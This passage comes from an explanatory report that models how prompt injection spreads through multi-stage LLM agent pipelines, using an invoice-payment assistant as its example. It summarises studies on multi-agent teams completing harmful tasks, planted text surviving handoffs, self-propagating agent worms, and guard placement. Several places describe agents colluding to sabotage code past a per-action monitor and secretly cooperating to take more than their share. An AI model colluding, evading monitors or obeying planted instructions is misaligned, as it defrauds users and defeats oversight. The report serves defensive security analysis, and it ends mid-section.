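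Hop survival also depends on both whether the next stage receives the hostile text and whether the text still affects that stage. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found that the odds of a successful injection fell roughly threefold for each turn the hostile text was delayed, largely because runs ended before the agent read it. A longer task might have given the agent time to read it.

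### Loops and repeated attempts

If an attack has an independent 2% chance of success in each round of a loop, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 rounds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. N7 is unlikely to return one invoice to N4 fifty times, but a supplier could send fifty invoices over a year. If the company's code stopped the loop after three rounds, the chance in a single run would be 5.9%.

Some published tests report results for both a single attempt and a series of attempts, so they can be used to check the assumption of independence. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's tests, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Those for Opus 4.5 come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last row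 uses VentureBeat's figures for the graphical interface.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

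The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every case, and the gap for Opus 4.5 widens with more attempts. This is probably because the single-attempt rate averages over easy and hard targets. If attacks on Opus 4.5 could never succeed in 37% of the test scenarios, no number of attempts could raise the success rate above 63%. Repetition still helps the attacker. With 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers succeeded more than six times as often as with one.

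Treating repeated attempts as independent is sometimes a reasonable approximation. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that repeated attempts were close to independent. It estimates that at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time, or 93.6% if the attacker kept resending the same prompt. The company should run its own repeated tests instead of raising a single-attempt rate to a power.

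### Stages that share a model

The invoice assistant may use one model for every stage. If a phrase fools that model at N3, it may well fool it at N5 too. In the extreme case, four entry points with a 5% success rate all fail on exactly the same attacks, and the total stays at 5%. At the other extreme, they never fail on the same attack, and the total is 20%. In general,

max(pᵢ) ≤ P ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k)

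whatever the dependence between them. For the four payment routes at s = 0.8, these limits are 51% and 100%, so the calculated 85% is only one possibility within a wide range.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses the lower of these limits to score how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. When an attacker has several alternatives, it takes the highest score, on the grounds that the attacker will choose the easiest option. This suits an attacker who makes one attempt, but the score may be too low for one who can try the email, the vendor documents and the portal in turn.

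Along a single route, a shared model can help the attacker. The correct formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(route) = P(hop 1) × P(hop 2 | hop 1) × … × P(hop h | all earlier hops)

The vertical bar means "given that". Text that has already fooled the model at N2 and N4 will probably also fool it at N7. If the stages all succeeded or failed together, the seven-hop route from N1 would work 80% of the time instead of 21%. At least one of the four routes would also work 80% of the time, close to the 85% under independence, but an attacker who could only send email would then succeed as often as one who controlled all four entry points.

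Testing each stage separately can't supply these conditional probabilities. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) argues that, in chains of reasoning, a success rate measured on separate inputs may not hold for the inputs that earlier stages produce. For example, N7 might catch most false invoices in a test but miss those that N4 has rewritten as tidy proposals.

Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest that assuming stages fail independently can produce a large error. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave models long sequences of software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks individually, which would predict a 35% pass rate for sequences of 20 if failures were independent, but it passed 72.7% of them. Part of the gap arose because the benchmark didn't grade every intermediate step in a long sequence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed invented facts through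 four agents with a check at each handoff. The facts escaped the separate checks at rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6% of the facts would survive, but 16.2% did. Neither study involved an attacker, so neither gives a survival rate for the invoice assistant.

An attack can also recover after a failed hop, but the formula s^h treats the first failure as final. In the invoice assistant, N4 might ignore a false account number in the email, but the same number could return in N7's objection or in an old note. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a similar process for ordinary errors. In its model, when the chance of recovering from an error rose from zero to 25% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps rose from about 10% to about 60%.

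Gasmi and colleagues also use conditional probabilities, in a study of 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models. Their chained attacks, which pass through several parts of an agent, succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. Under their formula, a chain can't succeed more often than any of its conditional steps, so every step must have worked at least 91% of the time, and the high rates don't show that adding steps makes an attack easier. In their banking fraud example, the attacker intervenes again at each step and even adds a tool, which a supplier who sends one email can't do.

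### Adding a ninth stage

Suppose the company adds a stage between N7 and N8 in which a model rewrites the approved proposal in the bank's format. The new stage adds worksheet rows and one handoff. It reads nothing from outside and can't make payments, so it adds no entry point or sink, and the number of pairs stays at 12.

This stage makes each route one hop longer. If hop survival here is also 0.8, the chance that at least one of the four routes succeeds falls from 85% to 76%. If ordinary code copies the fields unchanged, the chance stays close to 85%. An extra stage lowers it only if the stage sometimes drops or alters the hostile content. This calculation leaves out mistakes that a model could introduce when rewriting payments.

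Suppose the new stage also opens a page on the supplier's website to check the format of the account number. This creates a fifth entry point, one hop from the payment. The number of pairs rises to 15, and the chance that at least one route succeeds rises to 95%. Both versions of the assistant have nine stages, but under this model the version that opens the page is more dangerous than the original, while the version that doesn't is safer.

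### Splitting one powerful agent

The single call can't do everything the invoice assistant can, so a fairer comparison is with one agent that reads the email, vendor documents, portal and old notes, and can make payments, send messages and write to memory. That agent has the same four entry points and three sinks, so it also has 12 pairs. Its routes are shorter, with a single handoff from the model to the payment tool. At s = 0.8, each route succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 21% to 51% in the eight-stage version.

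Splitting the agent also makes it easier to apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each part only the authority its current task requires. In Iyer and Babu's example, an agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools to send, forward or delete messages. If it has those tools while reading a stranger's text, the company depends entirely on the model to refuse a hostile instruction.

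Using the scores from earlier, a single agent that did all eight jobs with all three sinks available throughout would score 9 at every step, or 72 over eight steps. Splitting the jobs into separate stages reduces the total to 9 (1 for N6, 8 for N8 and 0 for the others), but only if the stages have separate credentials.

Gasmi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time when an agent ran its tools in its own security context, and 62.59% when separate servers ran them through MCP. But the separated design was more exposed to attacks on the language model. The study compared two ways of connecting tools, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers split one model call into several.

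To reduce the number of pairs, a split has to cut connections as well as move tools. If the graph falls into separate groups, and group g has E_g entry points and K_g sinks, the maximum number of pairs is

E₁K₁ + E₂K₂ + …

which is never more than the product of the overall totals. The company could, for example, build two assistants. One would read emails and the portal and send replies. The other would read vendor documents and old notes, make payments and write new notes. That would leave (2 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 6 pairs instead of 12, provided that no text passed between them.

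The payment assistant still has to know which invoice to process, so the reply assistant would have to send it something. An order number that code has checked against the purchasing system carries far less information than a paragraph of text, and it can't include a new bank account. But an old order number could still do harm by bringing up an expired contract.

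## What experiments show about longer pipelines

The survival rates in the previous section were invented, but several research teams have measured how attacks fare when working systems have more agents, steps or handoffs. Their experiments changed different variables and tested different attackers, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a team of agents completed nearly four times as many harmful tasks as a single agent. In another, a manipulation lost more than half its effect over two handoffs.

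### Four things that can get longer

Researchers use words such as "depth" and "scale" for at least four properties of a system.

| What changes | Example in the invoice assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Number of agents | The company splits N4 into one planner for payments and another for replies |
| Shape of the graph | Stages exchange messages freely instead of passing work along in order |
| Turn at which hostile text appears | The false notice is on the third page that N5 opens instead of the first |
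| Hops the text must survive | The attack starts at N1, seven handoffs from the payment, instead of at N5, three handoffs away |

These properties can change independently. A single agent might read hostile text at its tenth turn without any handoff. Even in a team of ten agents, text may need only one hop to reach any of them if they share a message history.

The effect of a longer pipeline also depends on the attacker. A malicious user openly asks for something harmful, as when a dishonest employee tells the invoice assistant to pay an invented supplier, so the system can protect itself by recognising the request and refusing. An outsider who plants text in a document can't ask for anything directly, and the text has to pass through someone else's ordinary task until it reaches a stage that acts on it. Splitting the work among more agents could make a harmful request harder to recognise,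 but it could also make planted text more likely to be dropped along the way.

### A malicious user and a team of agents

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the user is malicious. They took existing sets of harmful requests for agents that browse the web, write code or operate a desktop computer, and gave each request to a single agent and to 12 differently organised teams of agents. They kept the requests and scoring rules the same and varied only the agents' roles, tools, connections and memory.

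Most of the teams formed a star, in which a coordinator received the request and gave work to agents that didn't talk to each other. In some stars, the coordinator had one executor with all the tools. In others, it had two, three or four specialists with different tools. Of the four browser specialists, one could open pages, one could fill in fields, one could scroll and one could click. Two other designs had no coordinator. In the chain, four specialists took turns in a fixed order, and in the mesh, they delegated to one another freely. The remaining four teams were stars and meshes with more memory.

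The main tests used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each system completed.

| System | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star, one executor, general goal | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star, one executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Star, one executor, one step at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
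| Star, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

GPT-4o completed more harmful tasks in a team than alone in 27 of 36 comparisons, counting the teams with more memory. But the number of agents poorly predicts the size of the increase. In the browser tests, adding a coordinator to one executor roughly halved the rate of harmful task completion, whereas dividing the tools between two specialists almost quadrupled it. Adding a third and a fourth specialist did not raise it further. In the coding tests, the rate fell as the number of specialists grew.

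Some of these differences are too small to interpret. A rise from 10 browser tasks to 38 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall from 10 to 5 or 7 easily could be. On the desktop, the chain's 15.9% is only seven tasks and the single agent's 4.5% is only two.

The completion rates also leave out requests that the agents carried out only in part. With two browser specialists, the agents took some harmful action on another 20% of requests without finishing them, so 58% of requests led to at least some harmful action, compared with 24% for the single agent. In a system that can send money or messages, even a partly completed request may cause damage.

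The specialists completed 95% to 98% of 42 harmless browser tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so a company that tested only ordinary work would have had no warning of the change.

### Why splitting the work can weaken refusals

Hagag and colleagues' proposed explanation is that dividing a task hides its purpose. Suppose someone asks a browser agent to set up a fraudulent account. A single agent sees the whole request and may refuse. In the star, one specialist receives an instruction to open a page and another to fill in a field. Neither instruction looks harmful, so neither specialist has a reason to refuse.

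The mesh results fit this explanation. All the agents in the mesh could see the overall goal, and they refused 78% of the browser requests at the planning stage. In the coding chain, four agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in turn, and they refused only 8.1% of requests at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suspect that this familiar routine made a request for malware look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

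However, the coordinator in a star sees the whole request, and it accounts for most of the drop in refusals. In the browser tests, refusals during planning fell from 75% with one agent to 40% with two specialists. Yet when the coordinator had just one executor, it refused 90% to 94% of requests if it had to produce a complete plan. The same model was reading the same request, so hidden purpose can't explain why it refused so much less often. Hagag and colleagues add that coordinators may concentrate on dividing up a task and leave other agents to judge whether it is safe. Differences in the coordinator's instructions could also have contributed.

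Specialists did sometimes recognize what they were doing. In the coding tests with two specialists, they refused 35.6% of requests after the coordinator had passed them on. The purpose of code may be easier to recognize than the purpose of a click.

Giving agents more information about one another had no consistent effect. When all the agents in a star could see the full history, the completion rate for harmful code rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. In the mesh, it fell from 20.6% to 15.0%. On browser tasks, the same change moved the harmful completion rates by only one or two points, but it raised the mesh's score on harmless tasks from 81.0% to 97.6%. With the full history visible, the browser mesh was about as safe as a single agent and at least as capable, but the same design did worse than a single agent on code.

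### Newer models in the same teams

The effect of splitting the work depended heavily on the model. This table compares the browser results of a single agent with those of the worst of the six star designs for each model in the same study.

| Model | One agent | Worst star design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 5% |
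| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% |

GPT-5.4, the newest of the six, also completed no harmful coding task in any star and only 1.2% in a chain. It refused nearly all of these tasks, whether they came whole or in pieces. On desktop tasks, it completed 11.4% (5 of 44) alone, 15.9% (7 of 44) with a coordinator and one executor, and 6.8% (3 of 44) with four specialists. These counts are too small to establish an effect in either direction.

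Developers who use a current model therefore have less reason to expect a fourfold increase than the GPT-4o results suggest. But the harmful requests came from existing benchmarks, and no attacker adapted them to a particular team. A request designed so that each part looks harmless might succeed more often against GPT-5.4.

The results apply only indirectly to a dishonest supplier. Hagag and colleagues did not test planted text, and they acknowledge that it may interact differently with a system's design. Refusal is the main protection against a user who asks for malware, and it works best when an agent reads the whole request. An email with a new account number looks like normal business even when N4 reads all of it, so splitting the work hides less in that case. But it may leave N7 and N8 without information about where the number came from.

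### ORBIT

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, introduces a framework for such comparisons that lets researchers change the attack, the defence and the arrangement of agents separately. On the 100 harmful browser requests, moving Qwen3-235B from a single agent to a star arrangement raised the attack success rate from 17% to 36%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 7 to 31 percentage points.

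This supports the earlier finding but isn't an independent replication, because the two papers share lead authors and browser tasks. Both also report 27% for a single Llama 70B agent, so some figures may come from the same runs. The choice of model again mattered more than how the agents were arranged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none of the harmful browser tasks alone and 5% in a star arrangement.

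In one ORBIT scenario, the arrangement of the agents made no visible difference. Agents assigned software tasks among themselves, and three-quarters of them secretly cooperated to get more than their share. Hagag and colleagues tried three arrangements with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, running each combination 50 times. The cooperating agents gained no advantage in any of them. Because the attack failed in every arrangement, the results don't show which one is safer, and Hagag and colleagues draw no conclusion from them. They describe most of ORBIT's detailed results as preliminary.

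A coding experiment provides better evidence that a harmful plan can go unnoticed when it is split into separate actions. In one test, an attacker controlled a single agent and tried to insert a vulnerability into a program. A monitor that judged each action separately cut the success rate from 72% to 12%. When two agents cooperated on the sabotage, the rate was 30% with or without the monitor, in 50 runs each. The likely reason is that each agent's actions looked harmless individually, as the browser specialists' instructions did.

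ORBIT also reports a "propagation depth", which is easy to misread as a number of hops. It gives each agent a score C of 0 if it refused, 0.5 if it planned to help and 1 if it took a harmful action, and averages the scores over n agents:

PD = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

The result for Qwen3-235B in the undefended star was 0.64, which means that the attack affected much of the team. This value doesn't indicate how many handoffs the attack crossed or whether it reached a sink.

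### Planted text that appears later

Delay can make an attack that uses planted text less likely to succeed. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* tested a single agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Each of the 20 tasks, such as finding a file or checking a calendar, normally needed three tool calls. The experiment added a hostile instruction to the result of one call and counted an attack as successful if the agent then used the attacker's address, file or other target in an action.

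With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 60% when the text was in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and 0% in later results.

| Position of the text | Attack succeeded | Agent read the text but didn't comply | Agent never read the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second result | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third result | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth result | 0 | 4 | 16 |
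| Fifth result | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Most of the later attacks failed because the agent had finished before it reached the text. When the agent did read it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 runs at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Those numbers are too small to show whether the agent became more resistant as it went along. The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are even less informative, since the tasks weren't supposed to need that many calls.

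The file tasks show the effect of task length because they usually required a second call. Three of the four attacks worked at the second position, compared with two at the first. With only four tasks, that difference means little, but the second position was clearly not safe in itself.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attacker's instruction, partly because it often answered without calling the necessary tools and so never saw the instruction. Its zero result therefore reflects both resistance and lack of exposure, as do some of the zero results in Leong's memory tests.

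The paper also tested whether limiting the number of turns would help, but it reports the result inconsistently. The abstract describes the attack's success as stable with limits of three, five and seven turns, while a summary of the four experiments gives a success rate of 10% with a limit of three and 65% with limits of five and seven. An analyst shouldn't rely on either version without repeating the test.

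This form of weakening does little to protect the invoice assistant. GPT-4o-mini could stop early, but a fixed pipeline sends every ordinary invoice through N5, which opens the supplier's portal and reads its text every time, even though that text appears late in the run. The experiment also involved no handoffs, so it can't show whether the text would get from N5 to N8.

### An opinion passed from agent to agent

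Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, followed a manipulation from one agent to the next. They asked chains of three agents whether voters should recall the politicians in 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns. Every agent received the same background material from Wikipedia and the politicians' Facebook pages. The first agent also read ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. It passed its opinion and reasons to the second agent, which passed its own to the third.

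Each opinion was a number from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for it). For the agent at position h, the researchers calculated

δ_h = average of (opinion with the comments − opinion without them)

over matching cases and chains. The comments moved the first agent's opinion by 0.171. The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, a total reduction of 54%.

The decline slowed along the chain, with the second agent keeping 61% of the first one's shift and the third keeping 74% of the second's. A set of comments against recall had a weaker initial effect in the opposite direction, and it faded less, from 0.066 to 0.047. The chains had only three agents, so these results don't show whether the influence would eventually disappear.

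Hsu and colleagues attribute the decline to re-anchoring, in which an agent moves back towards the judgement it would have reached from the evidence alone. The opinion an agent received differed from that judgement in 366 of 576 handoffs. The agent changed the opinion in 42% of those cases, and on average it closed 24% of the gap between the two. Corrections were larger when the gap was wider.

Three features of the handoff affected how much got through:

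- **Access to the source.** When all three agents could read the comments, the average shift in the later agents was higher by 0.032.
- **Reasons.** Later agents moved by 0.097 when they received both the opinion and its reasons, 0.067 with the reasons alone and 0.021 with just the numbers.
- **The receiving model.** An agent repeated its predecessor's opinion 76% of the time if both used the same model and 53% of the time if they didn't.

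These findings suggest that N7's copy of the contract is more useful than N7's position near the end of the pipeline. An agent can re-anchor only if it has independent evidence to return to. N8 receives an approved proposal but has nothing to compare it with, so adding ten stages like N8 might do little to weaken an attack.

The influence was hard to see in the agents' explanations. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, and the rest still shifted by 0.147 on average. An analyst who searched the logs for a supplier's exact claims could therefore miss a similar effect on N7.

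The experiment used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, and ran each condition once. It measured opinions, which can shift slightly, whereas a payment either goes to the criminal's account or doesn't, so a 54% smaller influence doesn't mean 54% fewer fraudulent payments. The comments also came from a real campaign, and nobody had written them to survive being passed on.

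### Preferences passed on through evaluation

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, reports a much steeper decline, but the measurement is less convincing. Three copies of a DeepSeek model answered questions using one of five styles, such as working step by step or citing evidence. One agent judged another's answers, and the style that won became more likely in future. Liu measured the influence of agent j on agent i as

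γ = ‖w_after − w_before‖ / ‖w_before‖

where w lists how strongly agent i favours each style, before and after 20 rounds of judging by agent j. To get the influence along a chain, Liu multiplied three such values. The average product over four repetitions was 0.0126, which the paper interprets as nearly all of the original preference disappearing.

The formula measures how much an agent's preferences changed, but not whether they moved towards the first evaluator's. Each γ was well below 1, so the product of three had to be small. That product does not measure how much of the first agent's preference is present in the last agent's.

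Random variation was also large. An evaluator that chose winners by coin toss produced an average γ of 0.134, compared with 0.202 for real evaluators. With six pairs of agents in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

When all three agents judged one another, their preferences became slightly more concentrated, which Liu calls a cascade. Entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent uses the five styles, fell by an average of 0.020 on a scale with a maximum of 1.609. Liu's mathematical test for a cascade also adds little, because Liu acknowledges that any positive influence between the agents would pass it. The experiment is a reason to look for differences between chains and fully connected teams, but it had no attacker, so it provides little evidence about how planted instructions would spread.

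### Content that travels unchanged

Hostile content can also last for many hops. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often self-propagating content passed from one OpenClaw agent to the next, using 30 chains of up to five hops for each of three ways of passing it on. The last column of the table gives the survival rate after h hops as s^h, assuming that the rate s is the same at each hop.

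| How the content travelled | Survival per hop | Calculated survival over five hops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged, in an add-on skill | 0.96 | 82% |
| Unchanged, on a web page | 0.86 | 47% |
| As text that each model had to write out again | 0.74 | 22% |

Rewriting weakened the content because each new version made its instructions vaguer. The difference per hop is modest, but it compounds. Over the seven handoffs from N1 to N8, a per-hop rate of 0.96 would leave a 75% chance of success, and a rate of 0.74 would leave 12%.

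Those percentages are illustrations, not forecasts for the invoice assistant. Zhang and colleagues' default model, Minimax-M2.5, was the most compliant of the five they compared. Their agents could also try several times to pass the content on, whereas N5 normally reports to N7 once. Each hop in their experiment connected two separate assistants, each with its own files and permissions, rather than two stages of one program.

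Even so, distinguishing copied from rewritten content helps when reading a graph. N4 may rewrite a supplier's persuasive paragraph completely, but an account number is useless unless every stage copies it exactly. A well-built pipeline therefore best preserves the most dangerous part of a fraudulent invoice. A later stage may not accept the number, though. The agents in the recall experiment gave little weight to numbers without reasons, but they had evidence of their own.

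Injected content also persisted in Bappy and colleagues' ten-agent pipeline, where it crossed four to six handoffs. They didn't test a shorter pipeline for comparison, so their result shows that content can travel that far, but not that the extra agents helped it persist.

### Attacks with more steps

A 2025 comparison by Gasmi and colleagues appears to most directly support the idea that risk multiplies with pipeline length. Their chained attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, well above the average for all the attacks they tried. They conclude in the abstract that complexity "dramatically amplified effectiveness".

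The study varied the complexity of the attacks but kept the agent's parts the same, so it didn't compare shorter and longer pipelines. About 40% of the 3,250 scenarios were simple attacks, which used one technique against one part of an agent. Another 30% combined techniques, for example by first getting the model to stop checking its inputs and then sending it a bad one. The final 30% were chained attacks, which moved through the agent's input, configuration, tool use, output and response.

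Gasmi and colleagues define an amplification factor as

AF = success rate of the complex attack / success rate of the simple attack

A value above 1 means the complex attack did better, but it doesn't identify the cause. The complex attack might use stronger techniques or give the attacker more opportunities to intervene. The extra steps alone can't explain the difference, because under the formula in the previous section, adding a step to an otherwise identical chain never raises its success rate.

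The finding still matters when an attacker controls several inputs. A dishonest supplier could send an invoice, upload a vendor document and edit its portal, using each step to make the next more likely to work.

### How well each claim holds up

"Longer is worse" combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs in strength and age.

| Claim | What the experiments support | Sample | Models |
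| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More agents make it easier for a malicious user to do harm | Often true for models that refuse less reliably, especially when specialists divide the tools. The number of agents alone doesn't predict the effect | 100 browser, 160 code and 44 desktop requests per design | Large for GPT-4o (2024), Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B. Small or absent for GPT-5.4 (2026) |
| Some shapes are more dangerous than others | True for particular tasks, but a star was worst in the browser and a chain was worst for code | The same requests | Mainly GPT-4o |
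| Planted text is more dangerous when it appears later | The opposite, mainly because an agent may stop before reading it | 20 tasks per position | GPT-4o-mini (2024). Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) resisted at every position |
| Planted content is more dangerous after more hops | The opposite on average, although content that nobody rewrites can lose very little | 32 recall cases and 90 propagation chains | Three models from 2025, and Minimax-M2.5 (2026) |
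| Attacks with more steps succeed more often because the pipeline is longer | No experiment tested this | 3,250 scenarios | Seven models from 2025 or earlier |

The strongest evidence that splitting the work increases danger concerns malicious users. The invoice assistant's main threat is a supplier or an impostor, so the fourfold increase with GPT-4o isn't a good estimate of its risk. The evidence that attacks weaken as they pass between stages mostly concerns outside content, but it comes from small studies and isn't a safe basis for trusting a long pipeline. Only Zhang and colleagues tested text designed to last, and it still survived 74% of hops when models had to rewrite it.

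None of these experiments varied only the number of handoffs, while keeping the tools, permissions and model fixed, and counted the harmful actions that planted text caused. The company could run a small experiment of this kind by building a second copy of the invoice assistant in which one agent does the work of N4, N5 and N6, giving both copies the same false portal notice, and comparing how often each pays the wrong account in the bank's test environment. Both copies would need the same access to the contract. Otherwise, the test would measure the effect of N7's evidence rather than the effect of removing handoffs.

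## Choosing where to put controls

The company can't guard every part of the invoice assistant equally well, because each check takes time and will sometimes stop a genuine invoice. The map shows which changes would affect the most routes to a payment, an outgoing message or a lasting note, and some of the best changes don't involve detecting attacks.

### Six kinds of control

| Control | Example in the invoice assistant | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
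| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove an entry point | Stop opening the supplier's portal | Attacks through email, vendor documents and old notes | The company loses a way to confirm orders |
| Remove a privilege | Let N8 pay only accounts already on file | A genuine supplier inflates an invoice | An employee has to add new accounts |
| Filter input | Screen emails at N1 for instructions aimed at a model | False statements that contain no instruction | Delay and false alarms |
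| Label origin | Record that an account number came from the portal | Any attack, if no later stage uses the label | Every stage has to preserve the label |
| Check a handoff | Compare N5's report with the portal page before N7 reads it | The page is false and N5 reports it accurately | Extra work on every invoice |
| Gate a sink | Have code compare each payment with the purchase order | Harm at other sinks, such as N6's note | Genuine exceptions wait for an employee |

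Removing an entry point or a privilege works no matter how an attacker words the text, so the company should consider those changes before it buys a filter. In the earlier example, text survived each handoff 80% of the time, and at least one of the four routes led to a payment 85% of the time. Dropping the portal lookup would lower the 85% to 69%, but this calculation doesn't account for the impostors the lookup would catch.

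Restricting N8 to accounts on file would probably help more. The payment tool would then reject a false account number even if it had passed through every earlier stage, as long as the assistant can't edit the file. An inflated invoice would still get through because the money goes to the right account, so N8 also needs the comparison with the purchase order.

Some gates also need labels. Without one, a gate can't distinguish between an account number from the portal and one from a signed contract.

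### One guard in different places

Suppose the company can afford a single guard that stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. At mail intake, the guard cuts the email route from 21% to 2.1% and leaves the other three alone, so the chance that at least one route leads to a payment becomes

1 − (1 − 0.021)(1 − 0.328)(1 − 0.410)(1 − 0.512) = 81%

Immediately before N8, the same guard cuts all four routes:

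1 − (1 − 0.021)(1 − 0.033)(1 − 0.041)(1 − 0.051) = 14%

Many attack paths must cross the handoff from N7 to N8, which makes it a choke point. Memory has a different choke point, N6, which is closer to the entry points than N8 is. Under the same assumptions, hostile text therefore has a 98% chance of getting into a note by at least one route.

| Where the guard is | Chance of a harmful payment | Chance of a harmful note |
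| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 85% | 98% |
| Mail intake at N1 | 81% | 97% |
| Portal text entering N5 | 70% | 89% |
| Handoff from N4 to N5 | 56% | 83% |
| Before the payment at N8 | 14% | 98% |
| Before N6 writes to memory | 85% | 21% |

A guard before the payment therefore leaves the memory write fully exposed. The company could add a second guard, but it should first move N6 after N7 so that a rejected invoice leaves no note. N7 would also have to review the note, because an acceptable payment can come with a false note.

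Four guards, one at each entry point, would also reduce the payment risk to 14%, but they would need four times the maintenance and would miss anything that enters by an unmapped route. The late guard is still more effective when shared state allows shortcuts. If every route can jump straight to N7, the guard at mail intake lowers the payment risk only from 98% to 96%, while the guard before the payment lowers it to 23%.

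The 14% figure is correct only if the guard's verdicts on the four routes are independent. If the guard always gave the same verdict on all four, the figure would be 8.5%, but an attacker who had found wording that gets past it would have the original 85% chance of success. The 90% figure also combines different kinds of attack. Code that compares account numbers, for example, might stop every false account but no inflated amounts.

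### Following a marker through a pipeline

A company needs to know where its own pipeline already stops attacks in order to place a guard well. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) measured this by putting a random string into hostile text and tracking it through 950 runs with five models. The string could reach four stages: exposed (it appeared in what the agent read), persisted (the agent wrote it to memory), relayed (a second agent read it back), and executed (the second agent put it in an outgoing report).

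An ordinary attack success rate measures only the last stage, but stage-by-stage results show that models with similar final results can fail in different places. In one set of tests, the hostile text was in a PDF, and both agents used the same model. The table gives the results for visible hostile text, with three runs per model.

| Model | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
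| DeepSeek | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini and the Claude models all have a final rate of 0%, but GPT-4o-mini left the marker in memory, where another model could act on it. The fifth model, GPT-5-mini, never opened the PDF, so Wang excluded it from the comparison.

The larger tests with ordinary text gave similar results. Claude dropped the marker when it summarised a document into memory, and none of 164 attacks succeeded. GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate was 53%. DeepSeek's was 0% when the text came through memory and 100% when it came through tool results, so testing only one channel would have been badly misleading.

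The protection Claude gave also seemed to depend on its role. When Claude Haiku wrote the notes, no marker reached memory. When it read a note that GPT-4o-mini had written, it put the marker in the report in two of three runs. A model may do well in one role and badly in the other, so the company should test the model at N6 as a writer of notes and the model at N4 as a reader of them.

The study also tested a filter on memory writes, a detector for injected instructions, a method of marking untrusted text, and a combination. According to the latest version of *Kill-Chain Canaries*, each failed on at least one channel, even though the attacker did not try to evade them. The memory-write filter stopped all 12 PDF attacks on which Wang tried it. The detector examined the agent's outgoing tool queries, but the PDF's instructions arrived in incoming text, so DeepSeek's attack success rate was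 100% with or without it. Similarly, a guard at N1 would fail against a false portal notice, however accurate it was on email, because it would not examine the text that carried the attack.

These results are more useful for suggesting where to look than for ranking models. Many groups had only three runs, and two successes out of three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 21% to 94%. Every test involved summarising a document and sending a report. The hostile texts were fixed and explicit, the defences were simplified, and companies have since released newer models.

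A marker also measures copying rather than influence. GPT-4o-mini's second agent read the marker and didn't repeat it, possibly because the first agent had reworded the instruction around it. But a claim can change a later decision even if none of its words survive, as it did in the Taiwanese recall experiment. For the invoice assistant, a false account number makes a good marker because a fraudulent payment has to contain it. An invented approval from the finance director would need a different test, such as comparing N7's verdicts with and without it.

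### Ranking the handoffs

Some handoffs matter more than others. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, developed a way to rank them before any attack occurs. It gives each handoff e the score

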